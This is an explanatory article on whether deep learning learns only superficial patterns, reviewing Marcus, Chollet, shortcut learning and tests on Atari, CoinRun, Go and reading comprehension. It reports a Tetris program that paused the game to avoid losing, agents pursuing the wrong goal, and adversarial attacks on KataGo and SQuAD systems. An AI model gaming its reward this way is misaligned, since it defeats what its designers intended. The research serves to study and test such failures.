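# Is Superficial Pattern Learning a General Limitation of Deep Learning?

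## What the claim says and how the argument runs

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their weights to reduce error on examples. It became the best-known technique in artificial intelligence after 2012, and today's chatbots, image recognisers and speech transcribers all use it. Researchers disagree about what such systems learn. A network that correctly labels photographs of cows may have learned what a cow looks like or that cows usually stand on grass, and an ordinary test would not show which.

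In *Deep Learning*, a survey of ten weaknesses of the technique, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) wrote that the patterns it extracts are "more superficial than they initially appear". He attributed failures in Atari games and in reading comprehension to a single cause, which he also blamed for the technique's weakness at inferring what a text leaves unstated.

### How a network learns from examples

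A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers of units. The input units hold numbers that represent pixels or words. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The output units give the answer, for instance with one unit for each category. "Deep" means that there are many layers between the input and output. Marcus stresses that the word describes the architecture, not the depth of the network's concepts.

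Training sets the weights. To learn handwritten digits, for example, the network receives an image of a 2, and the training program compares its output with the correct label. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over many images. Nobody writes down a rule for what a 2 looks like. Training only pushes the network's mapping from inputs to outputs to fit the examples. The 2012 image network that started the deep learning boom had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories. Language models mostly train without human labels. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the word that actually follows serves as the correct answer.

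In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, such as points in a game, instead of correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. DeepMind combined this with deep learning in its Atari system, which learned to map screen pixels to joystick positions and matched or beat human experts on many games.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples come from and how often each occurs. Developers usually shuffle their data and hold some of it back as a test, so a high score shows that the network works on new cases of the familiar kind. An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training distribution in a way that could matter to the learned rule. If most cows in the training photographs stand in fields, a photograph of a cow on a beach would be out-of-distribution. Marcus also uses two older terms, interpolation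 for filling in between known examples and extrapolation for going beyond them.

### Marcus's argument in 2018

Marcus spread the argument over several sections of his paper. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Game-playing systems fail after small changes. A successor of DeepMind's Atari system failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout once researchers shifted the paddle's height or put a wall in mid-screen, so it had no robust concept of a paddle or a wall.
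2. Reading systems fail after an added sentence. Networks that could find the answer to a question in a passage lost about half their accuracy when researchers inserted a distracting sentence.
3. Both failures have the same cause. Networks generalise to cases close to their training examples, a region that Marcus calls the "training space", and break down outside it, as he had found in 1997 with small networks that learned to copy even numbers and failed on odd ones.
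4. Open-ended inference means drawing conclusions that the input does not state, by combining its parts or adding background knowledge. Problems of this kind lie further from any set of training examples, so networks should fail on them too.

Marcus supports the last step by comparing the sizes of two problems. Sorting images into a thousand categories is a closed problem, which a large enough dataset can cover densely. Understanding language means relating a potentially infinite range of sentences to an equally vast range of meanings, many of which nobody has expressed before. He lists questions that people can answer without special training, such as whether you could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and how to repair a bicycle with a rope tangled in its wheel. He also had some direct evidence of the weakness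 he was explaining, since the reading systems of the day did much better when the passage contained the answer than when they had to combine sentences or supply background knowledge.

That explanation can go wrong in two places. The first is that similar failures can have different causes. A network trained only with the paddle at one height has had no evidence that height is irrelevant. But a reading network has been trained on a great variety of passages, so if a decoy sentence still misleads it, lack of variety is a less obvious cause.

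The other weak point is the assumption that the training space stays small compared with the space of open-ended problems. Marcus considered broadening the examples, but judged that this helped more with images than with language. Developers have since trained language models on an enormous share of what people have written. Questions about carrots and shirts may now lie much closer to the training data, even if the way networks generalise has not changed. A model that answers them correctly therefore does not refute step 3, which complicates much of the later evidence.

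Marcus limited most of his criticisms to deep learning as it then stood. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", as in "Deep learning thus far is data hungry". The exception is the heading about deep learning's assumption of a stable world. His conclusion was also milder than his reputation might suggest. He saw no need to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a toolbox that also needs hammers and pliers. He wanted to combine it with symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules to variables, just as the equation f = ma applies to any values of m and a.

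Marcus came closer to a forecast when he discussed training without human labels, for example by having a network predict the next frame of a film. He saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Next-word prediction is a similar method. If language models trained this way do draw open-ended inferences, his judgement was wrong, regardless of whether the rest of his argument holds.

He also proposed harder tests for the future, including answering open-ended questions about an arbitrary video, using what was learned from one game to do better at a very different one, and having a robot build tents or furniture from instructions.

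### Three readings of "general limitation"

The claim may only describe the systems that researchers had tested by 2018. On this historical reading, the same networks should fail again if someone repeats the tests. A failed replication or a flaw in the tests would count against the claim, but a 2026 model that passes them would not, because the claim doesn't cover later networks.

A stronger version of the claim is that any network trained on examples by gradient descent, whatever its size, will learn rules that hold near those examples and fail further away. More data widens the range where the rules hold, but the range stays limited. If this is right, then for every system, however large, some changes to a task should sharply reduce the system's performance without affecting a competent person's. The drop should also depend more on how unfamiliar a problem is than on how hard it is. It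 would be evidence against this version if the drop shrank towards zero as systems grew, on problems demonstrably absent from the training data, or if a network trained in the ordinary way learned a rule that held far outside its examples.

The word "demonstrably" matters because a defender can answer any success by guessing that the training data contained something similar. If that answer is always allowed, no result can count against the claim. Experiments in which the researchers choose every training example avoid this problem, so they are more valuable here than one would expect from their small scale.

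The strongest version of the claim is that no setting of a neural network's weights could embody the deeper rule. A single counterexample would refute it, even a network whose weights an engineer had set by hand. Marcus does not hold this version. He grants that with infinite data deep learning systems can represent any finite deterministic mapping, and he says that none of the problems comes from a flaw in the mathematics. With infinite data and computing power, he writes, "there might be little need for any other technique". His phrase "thus far" fits the historical reading, but his explanation, which he carried over from the small networks of 1997 to the large ones of 2017, fits a claim about the training approach. Most of the argument since has been about the training approach.

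François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the neural network library Keras, had taken a harder line in May 2017, in the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*. A network turns each input into a point in a many-dimensional space, which each layer bends or stretches a little. These changes must be smooth for gradient descent to work. Chollet compared the process to uncrumpling a paper ball. The resulting mapping works where training examples cover the space densely but soon stops making sense elsewhere. He called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can adapt to new situations with little or no new data. He argued that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas engineers can work out the physics and need only one or a few. He concluded that most programs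 either cannot practically be expressed as a network or correspond to one that training could not find. He wrote that more layers and more data would "only superficially palliate" some of these problems.

Chollet also predicted that nobody could train a model to read a product description and produce the source code, even with millions of descriptions paired with their code. He wrote that anything requiring reasoning was out of reach for such models "no matter how much data you throw at them". This forecast was wrong, as language models now write working software from verbal requests. In April 2026, Marcus called the programming assistant Claude Code "genuinely impressive" in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, though he added that it still makes plenty of mistakes. A defender of Chollet could say that newer training methods deserve the credit, or that programming turned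 out to be a field with very dense examples. Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes the claim "no matter how much data" correct.

Chollet has kept the core of the view. In a later edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, the textbook behind his essay, he writes that even the largest generative models break down outside their training distribution. Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026) quotes a blunter passage from the book, which he wrote with Matthew Watson, saying that whether a language model can solve a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is and has nothing to do with how complex it is. This claim can be tested, because it implies that even the best models should fail at very simple problems if those problems are new.

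### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains the same failures differently. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. It argues that many failures researchers had reported separately are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning.

A toy task, telling stars from moons, illustrates the claim. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the task and did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the link between shape and position was broken, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. At least three rules fit the training images equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the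 moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images favours shape, and people prefer it because of assumptions they bring to the task.

The same pattern turns up in less artificial cases. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's overall rate of pneumonia. The language model BERT scored above chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting cue words such as "not". A program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost. Geirhos and colleagues add that simply enlarging a dataset rarely removes the opportunities for such shortcuts, because the extra data contain the same coincidences, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

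Animals and students learn shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats appeared to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but they were actually smelling the paint. This story comes from a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Educational researchers describe "surface learning", in which a student memorises a chapter by rote, does well on a multiple-choice exam and fails when the questions call for understanding. If the comparison holds, shortcuts are a hazard for any learner when the test is narrow, not just for deep learning. Networks and people need not be equally prone to them, however. Background affects human vision as well, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that people cope far better when the usual context is missing.

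This account overlaps with Marcus's, but Marcus holds that networks fail to extrapolate, while Geirhos and colleagues deny that networks generally fail to generalise out-of-distribution. Standard image networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar", even though these patterns are unlike anything in their training data. The rule they learned therefore applies far beyond the training examples, but in a way nobody intended. Calling a network's rule superficial is thus a different criticism from calling it valid only near the data, and the first can be true without the second.

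The difference affects the remedy. If the problem is the direction of generalisation, changing the data, the architecture or the training objective might correct it. In the toy task, for example, a convolutional network could not have used position, because its design makes it treat an object the same way wherever it appears. Marcus knew about convolution but thought it solved only one class of problems.

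The shortcut account has its own weakness in how researchers choose their tests. A rule counts as a shortcut only relative to an intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution depends on who is judging. They also recommend tests on which most current models struggle. This is sensible for advancing research, but tests chosen this way can show only that failures exist, not how common they are.

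### The positions since, and Marcus's own

Researchers hold four main positions on the claim. Some, including Chollet, think the limit will last as long as networks learn by fitting examples. Others think networks learned what their narrow data allowed, and that broader data produces better rules. A third group accepts that the limit was real but thinks new methods, such as training language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, can remove it. A fourth group considers the tests faulty, or so demanding that people would fail them too. A person can hold one of these views about Atari and another about logic puzzles.

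Marcus has not changed his diagnosis. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he wrote that networks generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it. He said he had been making this point since 1998 and that it was the central motivation of the 2018 paper. He was responding to a study by Apple researchers in which models trained to reason step by step failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. He conceded that many people also go wrong with eight discs, but argued that machines ought to do better. He also wrote that deep learning was not dead and that language models were only one form of it. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (February 2026), he still counted reasoning among the core problems. Two months later, he described hybrids of networks and symbolic programs as a stronger starting point,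 though not a complete solution.

Marcus has been warmer about the newest systems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day OpenAI began to release the model, he accepted that it looked like a genuine advance. According to the testing organisation ARC Prize, the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games while it worked out how to play them. Marcus took this as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic models, but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisation that develops the proof language Lean checked the proof by computer and declared full confidence in it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to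 check new results*. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but insisted that it had needed extensive human guidance and that general intelligence had not arrived.

The same month, in an interview that Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses, Marcus said that companies had quietly given up on networks alone and now surround them with conventional code. If so, their recent successes support him, because the successful systems are hybrids. His argument is partly supported by the fact that the surrounding software, or harness, can change a model's score a great deal. But the Infobae columnist points to ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games the models have never seen, where the best score under one minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. The harness stayed the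 same, so the gain came from the models. It is harder to decide whether the symbols that GPT-6 Astra wrote support Marcus, because a trained network produced them. He can count them as the supplement he asked for in 2018, while his opponents can count them as something deep learning learned to do.

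## Tests of game-playing systems outside their training conditions

### Small changes to Breakout

DeepMind's Atari system, the Deep Q-Network or DQN, receives the pixels on the screen and the score, but isn't told which pixels are a ball. For each screen, its network estimates the points that will follow each joystick move, and the program usually picks the move with the highest estimate. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. After a few hours of training, DQN was opening a channel through the wall and sending the ball up it, where it bounced around behind the bricks and broke many of them without returning to the paddle. According to the caption of a widely circulated video, the system "realizes that digging a tunnel" works best.

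Marcus replied that the system had no idea what a tunnel or a wall is and had only learned what to do in particular scenes. Comparative psychologists call this kind of mistake overattribution, which means crediting an animal with more understanding than its behaviour requires. The video cannot show whether the system understood tunnels and walls, because it would play the unchanged game the same way in either case.

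In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious tested A3C, a more efficient DeepMind successor to DQN that learns from many copies of a game played at once. They trained A3C on standard Breakout and then had it play altered versions with no further training. Some of the agents saw only the screen, while others also received labels marking the bricks, the ball, the walls and the parts of the paddle. The table gives their average scores per game, next to those of the schema network that Vicarious offered as an alternative.

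| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and labels | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in mid-screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that reappears elsewhere after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

In a further test, hitting a brick won or lost a point depending on its colour. During training, the losing bricks were scattered at random. For the test, Kansky and colleagues put all the winning bricks on one side and all the losing ones on the other. A player who knew what the colours meant would aim for the side with the winning bricks, but A3C showed no preference for either side.

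The higher paddle is the cleanest of these tests, because the old strategy of getting under the ball still works. A wall in mid-screen requires a new way of aiming, so an agent might recognise the wall and still lose. Kansky and colleagues report no score for A3C on the unchanged game, an omission Marcus did not mention, so nobody can calculate how far its score fell. The scores also varied widely. With the higher paddle, the average was 0.6 and the standard deviation was 20. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later became customary for Atari games. The results are good evidence that this agent had not learned a general rule about paddles, but weaker evidence about what a fully trained agent would have learned.

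The schema network instead takes in a list of objects with attributes such as position and type, and learns small rules of cause and effect. One rule might be that if a certain object is at a given position and the player presses left, it will be one place further left at the next step. Each rule is a template that the program can apply to any object at any position, so a rule about paddles doesn't depend on the paddle's height. To choose its moves, the program looks ahead for a reward it could reach and works backwards through the rules to find actions that lead there. If objects in the game are moved, the rules still hold, so the program can use them to plan again.

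The schema network needs a separate vision system to find and track the objects. Kansky and colleagues tested it only where every quantity was a yes-or-no variable, events followed fixed laws and the program saw everything without error. Marcus conceded that the schema network apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's system, which learned many games. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the schema network's explicit rules, because the network learns how the game works, whereas A3C learns what to do. A neural network that learned to predict the game and planned with its predictions might also have coped better, but the experiment did not include one.

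### Training on many levels

In A3C's defence, the paddle was always at one height during training, so nothing showed that height is irrelevant. If that fully explains the failure, it should diminish as training becomes more varied.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to test this. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose how many an agent practised on and then test it on new ones. They tried the small network design from DeepMind's original Atari work and a larger one called IMPALA. The percentages of levels solved were as follows.

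| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | IMPALA: training levels | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap for IMPALA shrank to a fraction of a percentage point, although the training method and total amount of play stayed the same. A maze game required even more variety. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. An unfavourable reading is that this is an enormous amount of practice for a simple skill, which was another of Marcus's complaints.

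*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a suite of sixteen games. Agents needed to train on up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between familiar and new levels, and larger networks did better on new ones. In one experiment, the researchers made agents play the same sequence of levels every time, roughly as Atari training does, instead of drawing levels at random. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. This supports Marcus's claim that an impressive Atari score can hide a very narrow skill, as well as his opponents' claim that the narrowness owed much to the training.

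These experiments do not settle the central disagreement. The same program generated the training levels and the new ones, so Marcus would call good results on the new levels interpolation, and he never denied that neural networks can interpolate.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In the usual levels of CoinRun, the coin always lay at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

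To find out what the agents were pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept running to the right. The critic, another part of the same system, had learned a different substitute for the same goal. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

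The raw success rate would have hidden much of this, because it looks like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent of this kind collected the coin in 59% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Training on thousands of levels did not correct this error, because in every level running right also led to the coin. Variety helps only if it separates the intended rule from its rivals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A more telling result comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), whose agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and afterwards fetched coins from anywhere in the level.

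Here a rule held outside the range of the examples, which the stronger version of Marcus's claim says should not happen. The case is modest because the view in CoinRun follows the character, so a coin looks much the same on the screen wherever it is in the level. Langosco and colleagues got weaker results with a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right and gradually enlarged that region. The agents' play improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

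Some of the other tests have no right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with rewards for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Preferring colour to shape is a mistake only if the designers intended shape to be the goal, and the rewards didn't distinguish between the two. The coin in CoinRun is less ambiguous to a person, who knows from other games that coins are worth collecting. An agent trained only on CoinRun lacks that knowledge, and why it learns one of several rules that would earn the same reward is a question about training itself.

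### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The agents discussed so far trained in only a single game world with little in it. Failures in Go are harder to explain by narrow training data, because the best Go programs train on vast numbers of different positions and play far better than any person.

Marcus cited 2017 work by Huang, Papernot and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, who made game-playing agents fail using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. They tested agents trained with DQN, A3C and related methods in a variety of games. A defender of these methods can fairly answer that no normal game would produce the altered images.

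*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, against an attacker that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. The attacker was a second network, trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's weights.

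The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. After the researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost every game. They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one instead got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

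Searching further ahead made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games to the adversary. At 4,096 visits, a measure of how much it searches before each move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97% of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of a 50-game match. The adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

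People can use the attack too. One author, whom Wang and colleagues describe as a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of his games without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several of the leading Go programs in the same way. These wins show that the attack relies on a general idea that a person can grasp, rather than on one particular sequence of moves, though they don't show that a beginner could use it.

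KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this and two other defences worked:

- **Hand-made positions.** KataGo began a small share of its practice games from positions based on the attack, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues trained it further and obtained new versions, one of which won 56% of games against a May 2024 KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary discovered an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. That one won 91% of games against a December 2023 version, though at a much lower level of search.
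- **An arms race.** For nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that it judged the safety of a group of stones by a local rule that breaks down for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design without that bias towards neighbourhoods. It reached a professional level and still lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

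The defences made attacks harder and increased the resources they required. Even so, these results are the best evidence for Marcus's view among the game tests. The danger of a ring is easy to explain to a novice, and the variations that defeated the retrained programs make little difference to a human player. KataGo trained on many games decided by a ring, but each time it learned to handle only the kinds of ring it had seen. In CoinRun, training on a few well-chosen levels was enough to correct the failure. One possible reason is that an agent can recognise a coin from a few nearby pixels, while the safety of a ring depends on stones all around the board.

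Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter strategies outside its own style of play. The failure would then still be a matter of narrow data, but on a larger scale. They suggest training against a larger collection of attacks or a population of different players, which is sensible, but nobody has yet done it successfully.

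One can also object that the contest is unfair, because no human player faces an opponent who has practised for months against a frozen copy of them. People might also have blind spots that such practice would expose. This affects how to interpret the win rates. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their work, although KataGo had been in public use since 2019, so it hardly matters in ordinary play. But the objection does not explain why amateurs avoid these blunders without any special training.

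### Making the games easier

An agent may fail on a changed game simply because the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ruled out this explanation by making Atari games easier, which they did by overwriting the game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. Their collection, HackAtari, holds more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them simplifications.

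About 130 people, not chosen for skill at games, took part for comparison. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames each. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more.

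In Pong, a simple tennis game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell how high the ball is by looking at the opponent. When researchers froze the opponent while the ball was on its way to the agent, the agent played worse, although the ball was still visible and the game was, if anything, easier. Earlier researchers had mapped which parts of the screen most influenced such agents. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be watching the ball.

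These results fill the gap that Kansky and colleagues left, since Blüml and colleagues tested thoroughly trained agents and measured their play before and after the change. In some ways, however, the results make agents look worse than they generally are. The researchers picked the 15 comparison games partly because most agents did worse on them. People always played the variation last, so practice may account for some of their improvement, although fatigue would have worked the other way. Over a broader set of variations on 17 games, IMPALA's average score fell but stayed above the human expert level. Most importantly, every agent had trained on a single version of its game, so the defence that the training data were too narrow fully applies. The study does not test whether more varied training would have helped.

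Blüml and colleagues tested part of Marcus's preferred remedy by including agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels, as the schema network does. Changes of colour hardly affected them. Agents that chose their moves with decision trees, which are chains of explicit yes-or-no questions about the objects, kept their losses under 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But when the rules or the behaviour of the game changed, all the object-based agents still had large losses on most games. Recognising objects prevents an agent from learning some bad rules for choosing moves, but does not ensure that it learns a good one. For example, an agent can be given the exact position of the opponent's paddle and still learn to rely on that instead of the position of the ball.

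The people in the study also had a lifetime's experience of roads, balls and falling objects before their 15 minutes of practice, whereas an Atari agent starts with random weights. The general-purpose models that now play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are closer to people in this respect, because they have had a great deal of training before they play a new game.

### What it takes to have the concept of a paddle

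Marcus's claim that a system has no concept of a paddle is an inference about its inner workings from its moves. The moves support this inference up to a point. If raising the paddle a few pixels ruins an agent's play, the agent is not choosing its moves simply by where the paddle is relative to the ball.

The network may still contain something corresponding to a paddle. An agent might register an object correctly but never have learned to use that information, because something else worked just as well during training. The Go studies differ on whether the programs represent rings. Tseng and colleagues write that they fail to do so at all. But Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring, and found clear differences in a few channels of one layer, so part of the network was responding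 to the ring even though KataGo misjudged the position.

A concept may also be robust in one respect and fragile in another. The CoinRun agents recognised monsters and gaps in levels they had never seen, which is good evidence that they had learned something general about obstacles. But they had not learned that the coin mattered, so judging them only by their jumping or only by the coins they missed would give a wrong estimate of how much they understood.

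## Tests of reading comprehension with distractors and missing inputs

Marcus wrote his sentence about superficial patterns directly after describing an experiment that used SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. To build the test, online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). Each answer is a stretch of words in the passage, so a system only has to mark where the answer begins and ends. Researchers usually score the test by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "John Elway" and a system marks only "Elway", it gets 67 out of 100. By mid-2017 the best system averaged 84.7 and people averaged 91.2.

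### A decoy sentence in the passage

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives the example that Marcus repeated. A passage explains that Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", a strong system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

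The new sentence has the wrong game and the wrong number, and the number isn't an age. But it puts a name right beside the word "quarterback" and close to several words that resemble those in the question. The sentence about Elway doesn't contain "quarterback", so a reader has to connect it with the sentences before it. A system that looks for a name surrounded by words like those in the question could easily choose Dean.

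Jia and Liang produced their decoys in four steps:

1. A program changes the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with the most similar words according to a standard table of word similarities. Here 38 became 37 and XXXIII became XXXIV.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. For people, this was Jeff Dean, the name of a Google engineer.
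3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Online workers correct the grammar, and other workers reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

The main version of the test tries up to five decoys for each question and keeps the one that lowers the system's score most. The average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75 to 36, while people's fell from 93 to 80. Keeping the worst of several attempts penalises anyone who makes an occasional slip, so adding one decoy at random is fairer. On that version, the systems averaged about 47 and people 89. When a decoy made one of the four most closely studied systems go wrong, the new answer came from the decoy 97% of the time, compared with 27% for people, which suggests that most of the people's errors were ordinary mistakes.

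Two other results are further evidence that the systems were matching words. The systems did better on short questions, where changing a single word makes the decoy much less like the question, and when the passage repeated a phrase from the question exactly.

One of the sixteen systems used logistic regression, a much older statistical method, rather than a neural network. Its score fell from 50 to 23, a drop of about the same proportion as the others, so deep learning systems are not the only ones that rely on word matching. The training data encouraged it, because every passage contained the answer and few contained a sentence written to imitate the question. SQuAD covers many subjects, but, as in CoinRun, variety alone did not separate the intended rule from the cruder one.

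Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on passages with decoys, which raised its score on the main test from 35 to 70. When they moved the decoys to the start of the passage and changed the fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake names. Like KataGo after its training on ring positions, it had become robust mainly to the form of the attack it was trained on.

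### Leaving out part of the input

Researchers can also remove part of the input that a reader would need and see whether a system still succeeds. They have done this most often with textual entailment, also called natural language inference. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

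Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would be correct about 35% of the time.

The workers' habits had revealed the answers. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. To contradict it, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negative words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction, and so did "cat", probably because many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs. Such patterns, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts, are common. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference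 Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

A score like this shows that a shortcut is available, but a system that sees both sentences may not use it. To test whether such systems do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 88% and 64%. The gap suggests that the system benefited from the artefacts. However, a system using only the classifier's cues would have got almost every hard item wrong, so this one must also have used something else, such as the meaning of the premise or another kind of cue.

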